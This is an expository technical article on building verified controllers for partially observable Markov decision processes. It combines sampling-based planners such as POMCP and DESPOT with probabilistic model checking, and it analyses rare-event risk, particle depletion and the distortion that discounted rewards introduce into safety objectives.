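# Verified controllers for partially observable systems: combining sampling-based planning with model checking

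## The problem: controlling a system that is only partly visible

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of a system that changes at random, partly in response to actions, while whoever picks the actions sees only a signal of the system's state. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965, and it became common in artificial intelligence after a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, list some of its uses: robots with noisy sensors, collision avoidance for vehicles, treatment plans for patients with an uncertain diagnosis, and dialogue systems that infer what a speaker wants.

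For some of these uses, a good average result is not enough. Before a vehicle moves, its operator wants a bound on the probability of a crash. Two kinds of software each do part of that job. Sampling-based planners pick actions by simulating many possible futures. Probabilistic model checkers compute the probability that a fully specified system ever does something bad. When the two are combined, the planner proposes a controller and the model checker accepts or rejects it.

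### The model and a card game

A POMDP consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, a start state $s_0$, a finite set of observations $Z$, and a function $O$ that gives each state its observation. "Partially observable" means only that several states may share an observation. Some definitions make the observation random, but Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that such models can be translated into ones with a fixed observation per state and a polynomially larger state set.

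If the controller could see the state, the problem would reduce to the underlying Markov decision process (MDP), which is far easier to solve. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in an MDP, and a policy that looks only at the current state achieves it.

A card game shows what hidden state adds. The game comes from *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025), which uses 52 cards. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the deck to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Someone removes one card, each with probability 1/3, without telling the player which. The player may draw a card, look at it and put it back as often as she likes. At any time she may end the game by naming the card she believes is missing. She wins if she is right and loses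 if she is wrong.

Nine states are enough to encode this: a start state, a winning state, a losing state, and one state for each of the six possible pairs of missing card and drawn card. (Chakraborty and colleagues insert a neutral state between draws, which doesn't change the odds.) The player sees only the drawn card, so "2 is missing, 1 on the table" and "3 is missing, 1 on the table" are different states with the same observation.

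### Histories and beliefs

The player has a history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy maps each history to an action. Since histories can grow without limit, a policy written as a table would in general be infinite, so nobody can write it down in that form.

The belief is a more compact summary. It is the probability distribution over states that follows from the history. After taking action $a$ in belief $b$ and observing $z$, the new belief for every state $s$ with $O(s)=z$ is

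$$b'(s)=\frac{\sum_{s'} b(s')\,P(s',a,s)}{\sum_{s'}\sum_{s'':\,O(s'')=z} b(s')\,P(s',a,s'')}$$

and 0 for all other states. This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the probability of ending up in $s$, and the denominator is the probability of seeing $z$ at all.

Suppose the player's first draw shows card 1. Before the draw, each card was missing with probability 1/3. The probability of drawing card 1 is 0 if card 1 is missing, 1/2 if card 2 is missing and 1/2 if card 3 is missing. Multiplying each of these by 1/3 gives 0, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1/3, and dividing by that sum gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Card 1 is therefore certainly in the deck, and cards 2 and 3 are equally likely to be missing.

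Now she draws card 1 again. Both remaining weights halve, the division doubles them, and the belief stays the same. She would learn nothing more from drawing card 1 fifty times in a row. But drawing card 2 just once would rule out "2 is missing" and leave "3 is missing" with probability 1.

The belief MDP treats each belief as a state and is fully observable. From the opening belief, a draw leads to one of three new beliefs, each with probability 1/3. A policy can choose optimally from the belief alone, so solving the belief MDP solves the POMDP.

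The set of reachable beliefs can be infinite. The missing-card game has only twelve, but in a variant described by Chatterjee and colleagues, someone adds a second copy of one card and the player has to name the duplicate. With three cards and one copy, each draw shows the duplicated card with probability 1/2 and each other card with probability 1/4, so after $n_i$ sightings of card $i$, the belief that $i$ is the duplicate is proportional to $2^{n_i}$. The belief changes with every draw, and infinitely many beliefs are reachable with only four cards.

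### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller (FSC) is a policy that fits into a finite table. It has a finite set $N$ of memory nodes and a start node $n_0$. In node $n$, with observation $z$, it takes the action $\gamma(n,z)$ and moves to the node $\delta(n,z)$. For the missing-card game four nodes suffice:

| Node | Start | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing seen | draw, stay | draw, go to "seen 1" | draw, go to "seen 2" | draw, go to "seen 3" |
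| seen 1 | – | draw, stay | guess 3 | guess 2 |
| seen 2 | – | guess 3 | draw, stay | guess 1 |
| seen 3 | – | guess 2 | guess 1 | draw, stay |

The controller remembers the first card, draws until a different one appears, and then names the third, so it never guesses wrong. The chance that $m$ draws all show the same card is $(1/2)^{m-1}$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows, so the controller wins with probability 1, after three draws on average. An endless run of the same card is possible but has probability 0. Theorists therefore say that the controller wins almost surely, but not surely.

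Memory makes this possible. A deterministic controller with one node must react to card 1 the same way every time, and its best success probability is 2/3. It achieves this by ignoring card 1 and, on seeing 2 or 3, guessing the other of those two, which is right unless 1 is the missing card.

Definitions of the FSC vary. Junges and colleagues let both the action and the next node be random. For safety, randomness does not raise the best achievable probability, so Chakraborty and colleagues use deterministic controllers. Randomness can still help when memory is capped, since a random controller with a few nodes sometimes performs as well as a deterministic one with many.

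### What counts as success

Verification tools work with objectives defined over infinite runs. A safety objective requires that the run never enter a set of bad states, a reachability objective that it eventually enter a set of good states, and a reach-avoid objective that it reach a good state without entering a bad one first. Each has a threshold version, which requires the probability of success to exceed a given number $\alpha$. Threshold-safety, the most important objective in what follows, is the task of finding an FSC that avoids the bad states forever with probability greater than $\alpha$, where $0 \le \alpha < 1$.

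Safety alone can be a weak requirement. In the card game, a player who draws forever never guesses wrong, so she is safe but never wins. The sensible goal there is reach-avoid.

A deadline turns the game into a safety problem. Suppose the player must guess after at most $k$ draws, and a wrong guess leads to the bad state. She loses only if all $k$ draws show the same card and her coin-flip between the other two then fails, so she stays safe with probability $1-2^{-k}$. For a threshold of 0.9, three draws are too few (0.875) and four are enough (0.9375).

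### Finding is hard, checking is easy

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy exceeds the threshold. The result covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards, as well as "state-avoidance" (safety) models. Their proof adapts an older result that no algorithm can decide in general whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts some word with probability above a given threshold. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter and moves at random between states. The connection is easiest to see in a POMDP with a single observation, where the controller learns nothing as it runs, so a policy is a fixed sequence of actions, equivalent to a word.

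For safety objectives, Chakraborty and colleagues show that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some finite-state controller (FSC) does too. Checking every FSC in order of size will therefore find a solution if one exists. The problem is still undecidable because no algorithm can always stop when there is no solution.

The argument for this uses the set $W$ of beliefs from which some policy is safe with probability 1. Inside $W$, finite memory is enough, because safety with probability 1 means that no path, however unlikely, leads to a bad state, and ensuring this is a game over finitely many sets of states. The controller copies the given policy for $d$ steps and then switches to the finite-memory policy for $W$.

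According to the published proof, runs that stay safe forever enter $W$ with probability 1, but this is not quite right. For example, a system may start with equal probability in a harmless state or in a faulty state that crashes with probability 1/2 at each step, with both states giving the same observation. After $n$ safe steps the faulty state still has probability $1/(2^n+1)$, so the belief never enters $W$, even though half of all runs are safe forever. The theorem still holds because the beliefs along safe runs come arbitrarily close to $W$. Since the given policy strictly exceeds $\alpha$, the controller can ignore the remaining risk once it is small enough.

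Safety and reachability differ in whether the best probability can be approximated. The 1999 abstract extends its negative result to approximation problems. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that, for reachability, no algorithm can even separate POMDPs whose best probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3. A 2025 result shows that the best safety probability can be approximated in every POMDP. Threshold-safety is therefore undecidable only because the best probability may equal $\alpha$ exactly. In every other case, a fine enough approximation gives the answer, but this does not settle how long the approximation takes.

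Almost-sure reachability, which asks whether some strategy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1, is decidable for POMDPs, and Chatterjee and colleagues classify it as needing exponential time. It is undecidable whether strategies can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1. In Chatterjee and colleagues' duplicate-card game, a player can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she wants by drawing long enough before naming the most frequent card, but no strategy wins with probability 1.

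Limiting the memory in advance makes the search finite but still large. According to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025), finding a deterministic FSC with a fixed number of nodes is NP-complete. Even for the simple card game, a four-node table like the one above has sixteen cells. Each cell can combine any of four actions with any of four next nodes, so there are $16^{16}$ possible tables, or about $1.8\times 10^{19}$.

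Checking one of those tables involves no choices, because the controller is already fixed. Running the controller in the POMDP produces the product chain, a finite Markov chain whose states are pairs of a POMDP state and a memory node. The card game has at most 36 such pairs. The probability of reaching a bad pair can be computed by solving a system of linear equations, which takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. But the controller itself may be large, because safety with probability 1 may require exponentially many nodes.

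A sampling-based planner chooses one action at a time, based on the history so far. Because it never computes the whole policy, it can handle models far too large to enumerate, and its choices are often good. But it doesn't prove anything about those choices, and it has to compute at every step while the system runs, which may take longer than a tight response time allows. A model checker such as Storm or PRISM computes the probability that a complete finite controller stays safe. If that probability is too low, it can also return a set of paths into the bad states that accounts for the failure. But it needs a controller to check. Both tools can search for one by exploring part of the belief MDP, and the bounds they report are sound, but Fijalkow and colleagues note that in general these bounds are not guaranteed to converge to the true value. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore use the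 planner's choices only as suggestions for building a finite controller, which is then checked. A bad suggestion can waste time or make the search fail, but the check will still reject an unsafe controller.

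## How sampling-based planners choose an action

At each step, a sampling-based planner starts from the current belief, simulates many possible futures and returns one action. The system carries out the action, a new observation arrives, and the planner starts again from the new belief.

The planner needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state, an observation and a reward. The reward is a number for how good the step was. In the missing-card game, a win could be worth 1 and a loss 0. The planner looks for the action with the highest expected sum of rewards. A reward $k$ steps ahead is usually multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

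### POMCP: averaging simulated runs

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced the planner POMCP, which stores the belief as a collection of sample states called particles. After the player draws card 1, a collection of 1,000 particles holds about 500 copies of "2 is missing, 1 on the table" and about 500 of "3 is missing, 1 on the table".

The planner then builds a tree whose nodes are histories. Each node $h$ holds a visit count $N(h)$, an average result $V(h)$ and the particles that have passed through it. One simulated run goes like this:

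1. Pick a particle at random and treat it as the true state.
2. While the run is inside the tree, choose an action with the rule below, call the simulator, and move to the node for the resulting history.
3. At the first history that is not yet in the tree, add one node for it. Finish the run with a simple fixed policy, such as random actions.
4. Add up the rewards and update the counts and averages along the path.

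The rule in the second step is known as UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In history $h$ it picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$V(ha)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

where $N(ha)$ is the number of earlier runs that took $a$ in $h$, and $c$ is a constant that the user sets. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions with few trials.

Suppose 100 runs have passed through the history "card 1 drawn". Seventy of them drew again and won 90% of the time. Ten guessed card 2 and ten guessed card 3, and each guess won half the time. The last ten guessed card 1 and always lost. With $c=1$, drawing scores $0.9+0.26=1.16$ and guessing card 2 scores $0.5+0.68=1.18$. So the next run guesses, even though drawing has won more often. As more runs try a guess, its bonus shrinks, and later runs go back to drawing.

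When time is up, POMCP returns the action with the highest average return, leaving out the exploration bonus. Once the real observation arrives, the node for the new history becomes the root, and the planner discards the rest of the tree. The particles stored in that node become the new belief. Each particle is a state that some simulated run reached through exactly the real actions and observations.

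Silver and Veness also describe refilling the collection directly by sending random particles through the simulator with the real action and keeping the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. In the card game, only a third of first draws show card 1, so filling a collection of 1,000 after that draw takes about 3,000 tries. This method doesn't use Bayes' rule or a list of states, whereas an exact belief update can take time quadratic in the number of states. That is why POMCP could play a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, which has about $10^{56}$ states.

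### DESPOT: planning against fixed samples

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes the full version of a planner that the same group first published in 2013. POMCP draws new random numbers for every run, whereas DESPOT draws them all in advance as $K$ scenarios (mostly $K=500$ in the experiments). A scenario is a start state sampled from the belief and a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. The simulator uses these numbers in place of its own randomness, so within a scenario a given sequence of actions always leads to the same states and observations.

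In the card game, a scenario might be "card 2 is missing; 0.3, 0.8, …", where a number below 0.5 means drawing the lower of the two remaining cards. The first draw then shows card 1 and the second shows card 3, whatever policy the planner is testing. Because the random outcomes are the same for every policy, the planner can compare policies directly.

The tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario. With 5 actions, 30 observations and three steps of lookahead, a full tree has up to $5^3\times30^3$, or about 3.4 million, histories at its lowest level. Using 500 scenarios reduces this to at most $5^3\times500=62{,}500$.

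Even this tree is too large to build for long lookaheads, so DESPOT expands only the promising parts. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on each node's value. It gets the initial lower bound by running a simple default policy on the node's scenarios. It can get an upper bound by assuming the state is visible, since a controller with more information can do at least as well. The search repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound and the observation where the gap between the bounds most exceeds its target. It expands the node it reaches and updates the bounds on the way back to the root. It stops when the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out.

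These bounds apply to the sampled scenarios. When the gap is zero, the planner has solved the sampled problem exactly, but the real system may still behave differently. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. An adventurer can drive across four cells to a treasure worth between 101 and 150, but each move wrecks the vehicle with probability 1/2, for a penalty of 10. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at every step. Staying put is the best policy. With 50 possible sensor readings, each branch of the tree contained only a handful of scenarios, and in some branches the vehicle survived by chance, so about half of the computed actions were to drive.

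DESPOT addresses this with regularisation, a penalty on large policies. It maximises $\hat V_\pi-\lambda|\pi|$, where $\hat V_\pi$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ over the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of nodes in its tree and $\lambda$ is a constant that the user tunes beforehand. A branch with few scenarios rarely improves the average enough to offset the penalty for its nodes, so the default policy is used there instead. In the adventurer example, regularisation raised the average result from −6.06 to the optimal 0. But the penalty depends only on size, so a small policy with a rare and terrible outcome is penalised very little.

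### Scores and running time

Ye and colleagues gave both planners one second per action. Higher scores are better:

| Problem | States | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag (chase a hidden target) | 870 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag (chase with a noisy range finder) | 4,830 | −19.58 | −8.45 |
| Rock Sample, 15 × 15 grid | 7.4 million | 12.23 | 18.64 |
| Pac-Man with hidden ghosts | about $10^{56}$ | 294 | 318 |
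| Bridge Crossing | 10 | −20.00 | −7.40 |

DESPOT's own developers made the comparison, and POMCP had a weaker default policy in some problems. Silver and Veness had reported a score of 15.32 for POMCP on the same Rock Sample grid, which is still below DESPOT's.

The planner needs its one second of planning per action at every step, because each new observation brings a new belief to plan for. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this may be infeasible when energy or computing power is limited, and presents a planner that does its sampling before deployment.

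### What the theorems guarantee

Silver and Veness prove that, with a suitable $c$, POMCP's estimate $V(h)$ converges in probability to the best achievable value as the number of runs grows, and that its bias shrinks in proportion to $\log N(h)/N(h)$. The proof assumes a finite horizon, meaning a fixed maximum number of steps, and runs that start from the exact belief. The theorem does not give a test for when the estimate is close enough to stop the search.

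Convergence can also be extremely slow. In Bridge Crossing, a person in the dark has to cross a bridge about ten steps long. Each step costs 1, and calling for rescue costs 20 plus the distance already walked. The best plan is to keep walking, but POMCP finished its simulated runs with a call for rescue, so a run that took a few steps first looked worse than one that called at once. The averages steered the search towards calling for rescue, and a larger $c$ did not help much. A simple enumeration finds the best plan, since there are fewer than $3^{11}$ (177,147) to consider. In the worst case, the running time of POMCP's search rule grows like a tower of exponentials.

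The guarantee for DESPOT holds after a finite number of samples. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the regularised value over $K$ scenarios with lookahead $D$, with the penalty that the theorem prescribes. Let $\pi$ be any other policy, let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $\alpha$ and $\tau$ be any numbers between 0 and 1. Three abbreviations keep the formula short: $M=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total reward, $L=\ln(KD|A||Z|)$ reflects the size of the problem, and $s=\sqrt{(2/K)\ln(2/\tau)}$ is an allowance for sampling error. Then with probability at least $1-\tau$,

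$$V_{\hat\pi}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\Bigl(V_\pi-M\,(s+\gamma^D)\Bigr)-\frac{M\,\bigl(L\,|\pi|+\ln(8/\tau)\bigr)}{\alpha(1+\alpha)\,K}$$

If some small policy is good, DESPOT's policy will probably be nearly as good, provided $K$ is large enough. The required $K$ grows roughly in proportion to the size of the small policy and only logarithmically with the numbers of actions and observations.

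With the settings for Tag (5 actions, 30 observations, $K=500$, $D=90$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\tau=0.05$), the right-hand side is negative for every choice of $\alpha$ when $\pi$ has seven or more nodes. This holds even if $\pi$ earns the maximum reward at every step. Rewards are never negative, so the bound then gives no information. Even a policy that takes one action and reacts separately to eight observations has nine nodes. The theorem therefore cannot explain why DESPOT does well on Tag.

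A larger $K$ would make the bound meaningful, but the bound would still not guarantee safety. The theorem compares DESPOT's policy with other policies, so if every policy is dangerous, a nearly optimal one is too. It also covers the policy tree from a single planning call, while the running system takes only the tree's first action before planning again. Finally, the theorem assumes that scenarios are sampled from the true belief, but DESPOT approximates the belief with particles, which it updates after every real step.

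### A disaster with probability 0.001

Suppose one action causes a crash with probability 0.001 and otherwise yields slightly more reward than a safe alternative. DESPOT samples 500 independent scenarios. The probability that none of them contains the crash is $0.999^{500}\approx0.61$. When none does, the risky action looks safe and the planner picks it.

In another 30% of calls, exactly one scenario contains the crash, so the planner estimates the risk at 0.002, twice the true value. In the remaining 9%, the estimate is 0.004 or more. No sample of 500 scenarios can give the correct value. The planner would need 2,995 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including at least one crash.

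If the planner faces the same choice at 100 successive steps, with fresh scenarios each time, it takes the risk in about 61 of them, and the total probability of a crash is about 6%, so the system misses a safety threshold of 0.95. Looking further ahead doesn't fix this, because at every step the search can plan to take the risk now and never again. If the reward measures only safety, the two actions tie whenever the sample contains no crash, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

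POMCP makes many more runs, up to hundreds of thousands per second according to Silver and Veness. With 100,000 runs through the risky action at the root, about 100 would crash. But the runs spread out as the tree branches, so a deep node with 500 visits has the same problem as DESPOT.

Importance sampling is the standard way to handle rare events. The planner samples the dangerous outcome more often than it really occurs and weights each sample to correct for this. If the simulator produces the crash with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001, each crash gets a weight of 0.01 and every other outcome a weight of 1.11. The chance that 500 scenarios contain no crash drops to about $10^{-23}$, and the standard error of the estimated risk falls from 0.0014 to 0.00013.

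Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, mention a 2019 extension of the DESPOT analysis to scenarios drawn by importance sampling. The user must know in advance which random outcomes to make more frequent, and choosing the wrong ones leaves fewer samples for the real hazard. The method also needs the ratio between the true and the altered probabilities, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide.

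### When particles run out

Extra simulation runs cannot reveal a danger that no particle represents. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 0.001. A collection of 1,000 particles contains no faulty machine with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. In that case, every run starts from a healthy machine. If the fault can only have been there from the beginning, later updates cannot add it to the particles.

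The card game shows an extreme case. With only ten particles after card 1 has appeared, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all ten have the same missing card. Naming that card would then win every simulated run, although it wins only half of real games. If the player draws again and sees that card, no particle can reproduce the observation and the collection is empty.

Particle depletion gets worse over long histories. In POMCP, the new belief consists of the simulated runs that matched the real action and observation. If 10,000 runs took the chosen action and the real observation had probability 0.001, about ten particles are left. Silver and Veness handled this by adding particles made by randomly changing existing ones. For Battleship they swapped or moved ships, and for Pac-Man they moved one or two ghosts. Someone has to design such changes for each problem, and the resulting particles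 need not approximate the true belief.

Another approach keeps every particle and multiplies its weight by the probability of the real observation in that particle's state, so particles that fit poorly lose weight but stay in the set. Weighting matters most when observations are continuous, such as a distance measured to many decimals, because two runs then never produce the same observation and matching fails completely. On the Light Dark benchmark, which has continuous observations, POMCP scored −14.86 with one second per step, while Sparse-PFT, a planner that Lim and colleagues built on weighted particles, scored 58.9.

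Lim and colleagues also prove how accurate weighted particles are. Let $f$ be a function of the state with absolute value at most $f_{\max}$, such as 1 for "faulty" and 0 for "healthy". With $C$ particles, the weighted average of $f$ is within $\lambda$ of its true average under the belief with probability at least

$$1-3\exp\left(-C\,t^2\right),\qquad t=\frac{\lambda}{f_{\max}\,d}-\frac{1}{\sqrt C}$$

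as long as $t$ is positive. Here $d$ is an upper limit on how much more likely the observations can make a sequence of states than it was before them. If the observations reveal nothing, $d=1$.

To estimate a risk of 0.001 to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 9.1 million particles when $d=1$ and a hundred times as many when $d=10$. Fewer particles may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

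Lim and colleagues use this bound to show that, with enough particles, a whole plan computed on weighted particles comes as close as desired to the best achievable value. The number of particles needed does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, but the guarantee is highly sensitive to the planning horizon. The guarantee also requires an exact belief update after every real step. In their experiments, they used a second particle filter for that update.

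### Bounds that hold with certainty

All of these guarantees hold either in the limit or with high probability. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023; extended April 2025) derives bounds that are certain at any point in the search. The method can be added to POMCP or DESPOT. It sums the exact probabilities of all distinct simulated paths. For the probability the search has not covered, the lower bound uses the worst possible result and the upper bound uses the best.

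For safety over a fixed number of steps, a path has value 1 if it stays safe and 0 if it doesn't. The lower bound for a plan is then the total probability of the safe paths found so far. Paths the search has not yet found count as failures, so the bound accounts for a crash with probability 0.001 even before the search finds it.

The method must find paths that together cover enough probability, which gets harder as plans get longer. If each step has two equally likely outcomes, a plan of 15 steps has 32,768 paths, and certifying a safety probability of 0.9 requires finding 29,492 of them. At 90 steps there are about $10^{27}$ paths. The method also needs explicit probabilities for transitions and observations, so a simulator alone is not enough, and states and observations must be discrete. The basic result covers a finite horizon. Barenboim and Indelman extend it to infinite runs by discounting,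 but the extended result does not bound the probability of staying safe forever.

Barenboim and Indelman also tested whether the bounds lead to better decisions, by choosing the action with the highest lower bound. With a horizon of 5, this raised DESPOT's score on the small Tiger problem from 2.82 to 3.74, but made no clear difference on the much larger Laser Tag (−5.29 against −5.10). With a horizon of 15, a version of POMCP that also uses the bounds to guide its search scored 8.50 on Rock Sample, against 5.69 for the original. On a navigation task the original did better, scoring 68.45 against 61.21. They attribute this to the search being conservative, because it has to consider the best and worst cases.

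### Two calls, two answers

Both planners depend on random numbers, so two calls with the same history can return different actions. In the crash example, DESPOT takes the risky action in about 61% of calls and usually takes the safe one in the rest. A time limit also adds variation, since a busy computer completes fewer runs. Neither planner therefore defines a deterministic policy.

Fixing the random seed and the number of runs makes a planner's answers repeatable. Chakraborty and colleagues, who use DESPOT to suggest actions, store each answer instead. When a query extends an earlier one, they reuse the stored actions for the shared part and call DESPOT only for the rest. This gives them a consistent policy to learn from, but it also preserves mistakes. If DESPOT chose a risky action because none of its 500 scenarios contained a crash, that action stays in the table, and only the later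 check of the whole controller can expose it.

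## Stating a safety goal as a reward the planner can optimise

POMCP and DESPOT maximise an expected sum of discounted rewards. Neither takes a goal such as "avoid the bad states forever with probability above 0.9" as input, so someone has to turn the goal into a reward first.

### The construction

Chakraborty and colleagues treat every bad state as final, since a run that enters one has already failed. They add a state $q$ with its own observation. Every action in a bad state gives a reward of −1 and leads to $q$, where the system stays forever. All other rewards are 0, so a run receives the −1 at most once.

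Without discounting, a run has a total reward of −1 if it enters a bad state and 0 if it stays safe. The expected total reward is therefore the negative of the probability of failure, and adding 1 gives the probability of staying safe.

The planners do discount, however. Let $\lambda$ be the discount factor (the $\gamma$ of the planners' own formulas), and let $T$ be the step at which a run first enters a bad state, counting the start as step 0. The run then collects $-\lambda^T$. Adding 1 to the expected discounted reward gives policy $\sigma$ the score

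$$S_\lambda(\sigma)=1-\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\,P^\sigma(T=k),\qquad P^\sigma(\text{safe forever})=\lim_{\lambda\to1}S_\lambda(\sigma).$$

Since $\lambda^k$ is at most 1, the score is never below the true probability of staying safe. Discounting makes a policy look safer than it is by giving less weight to late failures. When the goal is to reach a target, discounting instead underestimates the probability of success. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* that if the best policy needs $n$ steps to reach the target with probability $p$, its discounted value can be as low as $\gamma^n p$.

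### How much a late disaster weighs

Chakraborty and colleagues ran DESPOT with its default $\lambda=0.95$. This gives a crash at step 50 a weight of $0.95^{50}\approx0.077$, so the planner penalises a crash that is sure to happen at step 50 slightly less than an 8% risk of a crash now.

The last column of the table gives the score of a machine that fails with probability 0.001 at every step. It is certain to fail eventually, so its true probability of staying safe forever is 0.

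| $\lambda$ | Weight of a disaster at step 50 | First step with weight below 0.1 | Score of the failing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 45 | 0.981 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 230 | 0.910 |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 2,302 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 23,025 | 0.091 |

A larger $\lambda$ gives a more accurate score but makes planning harder. If the planner stops looking ahead once the weight falls below 0.01, it needs to look 90 steps ahead at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 4,603 steps ahead at $\lambda = 0.999$. The error terms in DESPOT's guarantee also contain the factor $1/(1-\lambda)$, which grows from 20 to 1,000 between these two values.

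A search may never end if the discount factor $\lambda$ is exactly 1. Ho and colleagues show this for HSVI2, a planner that computes its policy before deployment. HSVI2 ends a trial run once the gap between its upper and lower bounds is smaller than an allowance. This allowance grows with depth when $\lambda$ is below 1, but stays constant when $\lambda$ is 1, so a run can cycle through the same beliefs forever. Ho and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by storing beliefs in a graph that allows loops, and it gives sound upper and lower bounds on the undiscounted probability.

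### Why no discounted reward is exact

A better-designed reward would not remove the problem. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove this for reinforcement learning, where the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. They call a translation from goal to reward optimality-preserving if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the goal. For reaching a target, no single discounted reward is optimality-preserving for all transition probabilities, even if it can depend on the whole history. They add that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

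*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) compares a fast, unreliable route with a slow, certain one. Suppose route A reaches the target in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. Route B first enters a waiting state, which it leaves for the target with probability 0.001 per step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. Under the usual reward, as the paper describes it, a run that first reaches the target at step $k$ earns $\gamma^k$.

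At a discount factor of 0.95, route A earns 0.855 and route B only 0.018, so the reward favours the wrong route. At 0.9999, route B earns 0.909 and route A earns 0.900, so the reward favours the right one. But if the probability of leaving the waiting state is only 0.00001, route B earns 0.091 at the same discount factor. For any discount factor below 1, the reward favours the wrong route if route B is slow enough.

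A planner for a known POMDP has an advantage, because its user can choose $\lambda$ after seeing the probabilities. This is enough for fully visible systems. Alur and colleagues restate an earlier result that every finite MDP has a discount factor above which a suitable discounted reward yields exactly optimal policies, though this threshold depends on the transition probabilities. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) likewise shows that, in an MDP, every discounted-optimal policy is also optimal in the long run if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

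A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, and one of them is always optimal. The best therefore beats the next best by some fixed margin, and a $\lambda$ close enough to 1 distorts the scores by less than that margin. A POMDP policy can depend on the whole history, so there are infinitely many policies to compare and the margin can be zero.

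Another difficulty is that planners return policies that are only nearly optimal, and a tiny change in the probability of failure per step can greatly change the probability of staying safe forever. A machine that never fails stays safe forever with probability 1, while one that fails with probability 0.000001 per step does so with probability 0. At $\lambda=0.95$ their discounted rewards differ by about 0.00002, so a planner that is nearly optimal for the discounted reward may choose either.

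### Choosing the policy before the discount factor

Chakraborty and colleagues cite the impossibility result and argue that safety can still be approximated to any accuracy. Their Proposition 1 says that, for any threshold $\alpha$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$:

1. There is a $\lambda$ such that a policy with a score above $\alpha$ is safe with probability above $\alpha-\varepsilon$.
2. If a policy is safe with probability above $\alpha$, some $\lambda$ gives it a score above $\alpha-\varepsilon$.

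The second statement is true in a stronger form. The score is never below the probability of staying safe, so such a policy scores above $\alpha$ for every $\lambda$, with no tolerance needed.

The first statement is the useful one, because it would let a user fix $\lambda$ once and then trust high scores. The published proof doesn't establish it. It shows only that a given policy's score converges to its probability of staying safe as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so a $\lambda$ close enough to 1 works for that policy. Another policy may need a larger $\lambda$, and in general no single value works for every policy.

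A system with one harmless state and two actions is enough to show this. "Wait" changes nothing, and "go" leads to the bad state. At $\lambda=0.95$, a policy that waits and then enters the bad state at step 45 scores $1-0.95^{45}\approx0.90$, although its probability of staying safe is 0. At $\lambda=0.99$, a policy that enters the bad state at step 230 gets about the same score. Such a policy exists for every $\lambda$ below 1, so the first statement fails whenever $0<\varepsilon\le\alpha$.

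A good planner would not choose these policies here, because waiting forever scores 1. But when the system doesn't allow endless waiting, even a perfect discounted planner can choose badly. Suppose the controller must choose at the start between two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor that ends in a bad state at step 45, with no way out. The right door leads to a bad state at once with probability 0.15 and otherwise to permanent safety. At $\lambda=0.95$ the left door scores 0.90 and the right door 0.86, so the planner chooses certain failure over an 85% chance of staying safe. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.96 reverses the choice, but with a corridor of 1,000 steps $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.998.

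The proposition also holds if we fix the policy first and then choose $\lambda$ to suit it, but this doesn't help the search, because the planner's policy depends on $\lambda$. If a user raises $\lambda$ to suit one policy, the planner may return a different one.

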